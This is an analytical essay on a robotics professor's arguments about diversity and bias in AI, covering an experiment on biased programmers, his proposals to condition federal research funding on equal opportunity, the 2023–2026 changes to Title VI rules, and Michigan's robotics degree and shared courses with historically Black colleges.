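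The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received representative data to train its programs. The other three received what Columbia's summary, *Biased Programmers?* (2020), calls a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths. Of these three, one got no further help, one got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder and a short guide to correcting unrepresentative data.

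Cowgill and colleagues attribute most of the bias to the skewed training data. About a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who had it worked harder. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder.

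The researchers found no evidence that women or engineers from minorities wrote less biased programs, so VentureBeat's headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, goes beyond what the study found. The researchers did find that two men's programs tended to make the same errors, while a man's and a woman's were more likely to make different ones, so averaging predictions across genders improved them.

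This is the study's best support for Jenkins's view. As with the depth image in the mug example, a second source of information helps most when it doesn't share the mistakes of the first. But the gain was in accuracy, and the researchers got it by combining work that people had done separately. They didn't show whether a mixed team talking in a room would do as well or would settle on its most confident member's opinion.

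The experiment also provides little evidence about the people Jenkins is most concerned with. About 5 per cent of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference. The bias test compared men with women. Predicting maths scores also gives an engineer less chance to draw on personal experience than, say, testing a camera on dark skin.

The experiment also didn't test whether diverse teams choose better data, because the researchers chose the data. If diverse teams do choose better data, the effect could be large, since the data mattered more than anything else. But a company could also get representative data by requiring it, whoever is on the team. Nobody in the experiment could refuse a harmful project, because everyone had the same harmless assignment.

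### Cambridge Analytica and the 2016 election

Jenkins cited Facebook's dealings with Cambridge Analytica, which he linked to the 2016 election result, as an example of a project that someone should have stopped. He told the University of Michigan that if more women and under-represented minorities had been in the room, "someone would have had the sense to say" it was very wrong.

Facebook had let outside apps collect data about their users' friends. A personality quiz gathered data this way on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never used it, and Cambridge Analytica obtained the data. The firm later worked for Donald Trump's campaign.

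Jenkins is right about the election only if a more diverse staff would have objected, Facebook would have listened, and the loss of the data would have changed enough votes. Someone plausibly would have objected. But Sandy Parakilas, who dealt with outside developers' misuse of data at Facebook in 2011 and 2012, has said that he warned senior executives about the lack of control, and the company kept giving developers access to friends' data for years afterwards. That access attracted developers to Facebook, and a more diverse staff would not have changed the incentive to keep it. More people objecting might have succeeded where one failed, particularly if some of them were executives, but Jenkins's argument requires people who can block a bad policy as well as recognise one.

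The last step is the weakest. Jenkins gives no estimate of how many votes the data changed, and without the data the campaign could still have bought Facebook's ordinary targeted advertising. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, by about 78,000 votes in total, so a small effect could have decided the election, but so could many other things.

Facebook let an app take data from millions of people who had never agreed to it. That was wrong regardless of who won the election, so his argument doesn't depend on the election.

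## How does he propose to hold researchers to account?

A colleague who objects to a bad project can stop it only if someone with power listens, and Jenkins thinks that in academic research the funders hold that power. He argued this in an August 2020 essay for VentureBeat, *Before we put $100 billion into AI*, while Congress was considering bills to spend up to that amount on AI and quantum computing.

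### The $100 billion essay

The bills referred to ethics, fairness and transparency. Jenkins called these great principles but said they "are not precise and lack a clear meaning". He wanted Congress to insist on equal opportunity, which he considered more precise because it is rooted in the civil rights movement.

Jenkins wrote that agencies should enforce existing civil rights law when they award research money, a fix he called simple and that the Black in Computing letter had also urged. He compared the government to a venture capitalist whose bottom line is the interest of the people. He reasoned that public money pays for university laboratories, whose doctoral students go on to build AI at companies and whose professors teach the undergraduates those companies hire. A funder that picks laboratories therefore also influences who will design the next facial recognition system.

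Jenkins proposes making a laboratory or degree programme ineligible for federal funds if it is not diverse and does not create equal opportunity "as required by law". Agencies would not fund researchers in computer science departments with only a token number of Black graduates, or researchers who had received millions but had "never successfully mentored a Black student". Agencies would reward researchers who combined inclusion with excellent science.

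The reward matters because mentoring can hold back a professor's career. Jenkins had told the University of Michigan that June that professors must choose between chasing grants and helping students who are falling behind, and that those who help "take a hit to their career". He argued that if researchers had to show in every application how they included students from different backgrounds, more professors would have a reason to mentor, and the few minority professors who now do most of the mentoring could do less.

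Ideally the funding agencies would make these decisions themselves. But Jenkins saw a conflict of interest, because the researchers who depend on the grants also review one another. He compared this to "the police policing the police" and included himself among these researchers, recalling how elated he was to win large federal awards. He suggested an independent agency to enforce equal opportunity across all federal research funding as one possible solution, though he added that he was neither a lawyer nor a civil servant.

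The essay does not settle on one standard. Its tests include breaking the law and having too few Black graduates. Jenkins also asked whether anyone would hold a stock that had never grown, which suggests judging departments by their improvement. A department whose share of Black graduates rose from 1 to 4 per cent would pass that test but might still look unrepresentative.

His own department, whose figure stayed at 1.5 per cent, would have had trouble meeting either measure. A strict funder could have cut off Jenkins along with his colleagues, however many students he had mentored. He deserves credit for proposing a rule that might have cost him money, but it should be changed so that it doesn't punish good mentors for their department's record.

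His idea of refusing professors sabbaticals at companies with poor records was more modest. On the June 2020 panel, according to VentureBeat, he called it "a placeholder measure" and said the real question was how to affect the funding. A university could adopt it without any new law. But a professor could resign to take the job, and the university would then lose a teacher without any effect on the company.

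### What does Title VI require?

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Jenkins told the University of Michigan that under the law "not having explicit discrimination isn't enough", and that anyone who takes federal money must show an equitable outcome.

That reading depends on the difference between disparate treatment and disparate impact, which Jenkins explained in his 2024 lecture at Indiana. Disparate treatment means picking one person over another because of the group they belong to, as when a department turns away an applicant because she is Black. Disparate impact is the overall effect of a system. If a department admits only students who took calculus at school, it applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule has a disparate impact if fewer Black applicants went to schools that teach calculus.

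Jenkins was wrong about the statute. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's English-only driving tests because of their effect on people from other countries. The Supreme Court majority treated it as "beyond dispute" that the statute bans only intentional discrimination.

He was closer to right about the regulations. Since the 1960s, federal agencies had also barred the bodies they fund from using "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect. In *Sandoval* the justices assumed, without deciding, that such rules were valid, but held that private individuals could not sue to enforce them. A student shut out by the calculus requirement could still complain to the agency, but only the government could enforce the rule, which is what Jenkins was asking it to do. Even so, the rules covered practices that led to unequal results and didn't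 require a laboratory to match the country's demographics.

Agencies seldom used the power. Rock-Torcivia's *NSF narrows anti-discrimination rules in grantmaking process* (2026) cites National Science Foundation (NSF) figures showing that fewer than 30 per cent of the civil rights complaints the agency had received since 2017 alleged violations of Title VI. The NSF dismissed 64 per cent of those for insufficient evidence or other disqualifying reasons and investigated 1.5 per cent. The figures fit Jenkins's criticism that researchers face little outside scrutiny, but weak complaints would also produce them.

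In 2023, after Jenkins made his proposal, the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A university that takes federal money and selects students by race now almost always breaks Title VI. Under Jenkins's plan, a professor who has never mentored a Black student would lose her grant unless she did, and the quickest way to save it would be to choose her next student partly because he is Black. That is disparate treatment, so the plan would push her to break the law Jenkins wants enforced.

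The Department of Justice (2025) made a similar argument when it repealed its disparate-impact rules that December, following an executive order from President Trump. It said that fear of liability drives institutions to balance their numbers by race. The argument is stronger against Jenkins's headcount than against the old rules, because a university could have complied with the rules by dropping the calculus requirement.

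The Department of Education (2026) followed on 24 July by repealing its own rules. The health department, which includes the National Institutes of Health, did the same that day, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. The NSF's repeal, which took effect on 4 August, also deleted a clause that had let NSF-funded institutions consider race to overcome past barriers. Jenkins had named both the NSF and the National Institutes of Health as enforcers of his plan.

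Eight days later, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel found three of the nine NSF education programmes it reviewed unconstitutional, in *Constitutionality of the National Science Foundation’s STEM Programs* (2026). According to FYI's *The Week of Aug 17, 2026* (2026), the three accounted for about $104 million of the $938 million that Congress had given the NSF for science education that year. One was open only to institutions where at least a quarter of undergraduates were Hispanic, which the office called a racial quota. Jenkins's rule would also make funding depend on the racial make-up of a student body. The office also wrote that statistical disparities can't justify a racial preference and that the government must identify specific past discrimination. The essay relies on low representation and identifies no such discrimination.

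This opinion comes from one administration's lawyers, not a court. A later administration could withdraw it and restore the old rules, but the 2023 ruling would still stand. An agency that stopped funding laboratories for having too few Black students would probably lose in court.

Some of the plan could survive. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, according to the National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025), so an agency can still act against a laboratory that deliberately excludes Black students. The Office of Legal Counsel also accepted that the NSF may fund projects that treat everyone alike, even if women benefit more than men. By the same logic, the NSF could reward professors for mentoring struggling students of any race.

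The independent agency looks more useful now than it did in 2020, because a single executive order has since led several departments to drop their rules. It might have kept those rules, but it too would have had to follow court rulings.

### Three per cent or thirteen?

Even if the law allowed a headcount, a funder would have to decide what number to expect. If a researcher picks 30 students at random over a career from a large pool in which a share *p* is Black, the chance that none of them is Black is (1 − *p*)³⁰.

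| Black share of the pool | Black students expected among 30 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.45 | 64% |
| 3% | 0.9 | 40% |
| 13% | 3.9 | 1.5% |

The lowest share, 3 per cent, is the top of the range Jenkins gave the University of Michigan in June 2020 for the Black share of its computer science majors. The highest, 13 per cent, is close to the Black share of the American population. If the pool is 3 per cent Black, 40 in every 100 researchers who choose students without bias will never mentor a Black student, and his rule would punish all 40. If the pool is 13 per cent Black, the rule would punish only one or two in every 100.

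Jenkins prefers to compare a laboratory's members with the population. He told the University of Michigan that a laboratory whose members "don't represent the American people" is not a good investment for the public. A professor could object that she can choose only from the students who apply.

Jenkins replies that departments help make the pool small. He said in the same interview that under-represented students felt they were being "weeded out" of computing, and in the essay he accused universities of picking winners and losers by "grade policing". If funders judged a department against its current share of Black majors, a department that drove Black students away would face a lower standard.

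This is a good reason not to use the current pool as the benchmark, but it doesn't justify using the whole population, because departments did not cause everything that happened to students before they arrived. A funder could instead compare who starts a degree with who finishes it. If Black students were 6 per cent of those in the first programming course and 3 per cent of those who graduated, the department would have kept them at about half the rate of everyone else. That would be evidence about the department itself, though not proof of discrimination.

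It would also help to judge departments rather than individuals. A researcher with 30 students could easily have no Black students by chance. But a random sample of 2,500 Americans would include about 325 Black people, and Michigan had 39 Black computer science majors in 2020. Chance can't explain that gap, although the numbers alone don't show how much of it is the department's fault.

### The robotics degree and the shared courses

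Jenkins was trying to draw more African-American students into robotics and computer science long before he proposed penalties. In 2008 he led Brown's part of an alliance between research universities and historically Black colleges, which were founded to educate Black students when most other colleges excluded them. Brown University (2008) reported that the NSF gave the alliance $2 million over three years for this purpose.

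Jenkins led the design of an undergraduate robotics degree at Michigan, which opened in 2022. In *The Michigan Robotics Undergraduate Curriculum* (2023), he, Atkins and colleagues say they want success to depend on "intellectual ability and drive instead of where one attended high school".

They pursue this partly by changing the order in which students learn mathematics. Engineering students usually take calculus first and linear algebra much later. Robots and AI depend on linear algebra, which deals with large systems of equations and can be learned without calculus. Michigan's Robotics 101 therefore teaches it in the first term, through programming projects such as building a 3D map for a robot. Students whose schools had no advanced calculus start much closer to level with everyone else. This removes the kind of barrier that disparate-impact rules were meant to catch. Because the change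 applies to all students alike, even the lawyers who struck down the NSF programmes would have little to object to.

Human-Robot Systems is the degree's second-year gateway course. Student teams talk to the people concerned, build something, and work out how to test its effectiveness, possible harms and benefits. Jenkins said the right answer may be something very simple, or a change of procedure with no new machine. When engineers build an elaborate system that nobody needed, he said, "somebody should have said, 'Maybe not.'" In 2020 he had expected a more diverse staff at Facebook to object in this way, whereas the course tries to teach every student to do it. The degree had 17 graduates by October 2024, so it was too early to tell whether they would raise such objections with an employer.

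The shared courses, which Jenkins calls Distributed Teaching Collaboratives, grew partly out of a conversation with Todd Shurn of Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington. As Jenkins told the story at Indiana, Shurn came to him because Howard students wanted to build a robot that felt Black. Jenkins agreed, but said they would need linear algebra, differential equations and more. Shurn declined, saying that was too much maths. Jenkins concluded that he should help to teach the maths differently.

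The first shared class, in linear algebra, ran in autumn 2020. According to Michigan Engineering's *Diversifying robotics with a one-of-a-kind collaborative teaching model* (2024), Jessy Grizzle of Michigan wrote a free textbook and taught the class with Dwayne Joseph of Morehouse College, a historically Black college in Atlanta. They had 39 students at Michigan, 12 at Morehouse and one at nearby Spelman College. Other partners include Howard University, Florida A&M University and Berea College, a tuition-free college in Kentucky that mainly serves Appalachia.

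Professors develop each course together and publish the materials, and each college then teaches it to its own students. This saves a lot of work for the partners, who often teach three or four courses a term while Jenkins teaches one. For the programming course, Michigan also supplies small wheeled robots that cost $360 each. In return, Jenkins gets to know students he would like to recruit for graduate school, and he says the partners are often better teachers.

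By autumn 2024, 185 students at the historically Black colleges had taken Robotics 101, compared with nearly 1,000 at Michigan. Those colleges had supplied a quarter of the first class but only about 16 per cent of all students by then, so most of the growth had come at Michigan. Jenkins put the rate at about 100 students a year at the historically Black colleges and 200 a term at Michigan. Morehouse now teaches linear algebra this way on its own, which is a better sign of lasting benefit. The robotics degree grew from more than 100 majors after its first year to more than 200 in October 2024.

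These figures don't show how many of the majors are Black, which would be the first thing to check by the 2020 essay's standards. They also don't show how many students from the partner colleges went on to doctorates. Jenkins and his colleagues planned a diversity advisory board and long-term student surveys, which could supply both numbers.

Most of the extra money came from the Toyota Research Institute, Amazon and the Sloan Foundation, a private charity. Jenkins said in 2024 that the courses could not continue or expand without such supporters. In the essay, he had instead wanted the government to give every researcher a reason to take part. A professor elsewhere who joins a shared course today still gives up time she could have spent on a grant application.

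### What changed between 2020 and 2026?

In 2020 Jenkins had wanted to attach a condition to funding, but in the 2026 interview he mainly asked for the funding and didn't mention Title VI or making anyone ineligible. He urged Americans to pay for science and for "a diverse and excellent body of scholars", and recommended the shared courses as a way to make higher education more affordable and efficient. The Citadel's *Guest Lectures on AI and Robotics* (2026), a brief notice of a talk he gave that February at the military college in South Carolina, mentions robotics education and probabilistic inference but no rules for funders.

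The contrast arises partly because Cunningham asked him about teaching, not grants. The first shared class began within weeks of the essay, so he did not turn to courses only after giving up on penalties. In 2024 he still thought that incentives decide what professors do. Asked at Indiana how to build ethics into technical teaching, he said that until funders and tenure committees really judged him on it, "it's not going to matter". In the meantime he would "take what I can get" and concentrate on one class.
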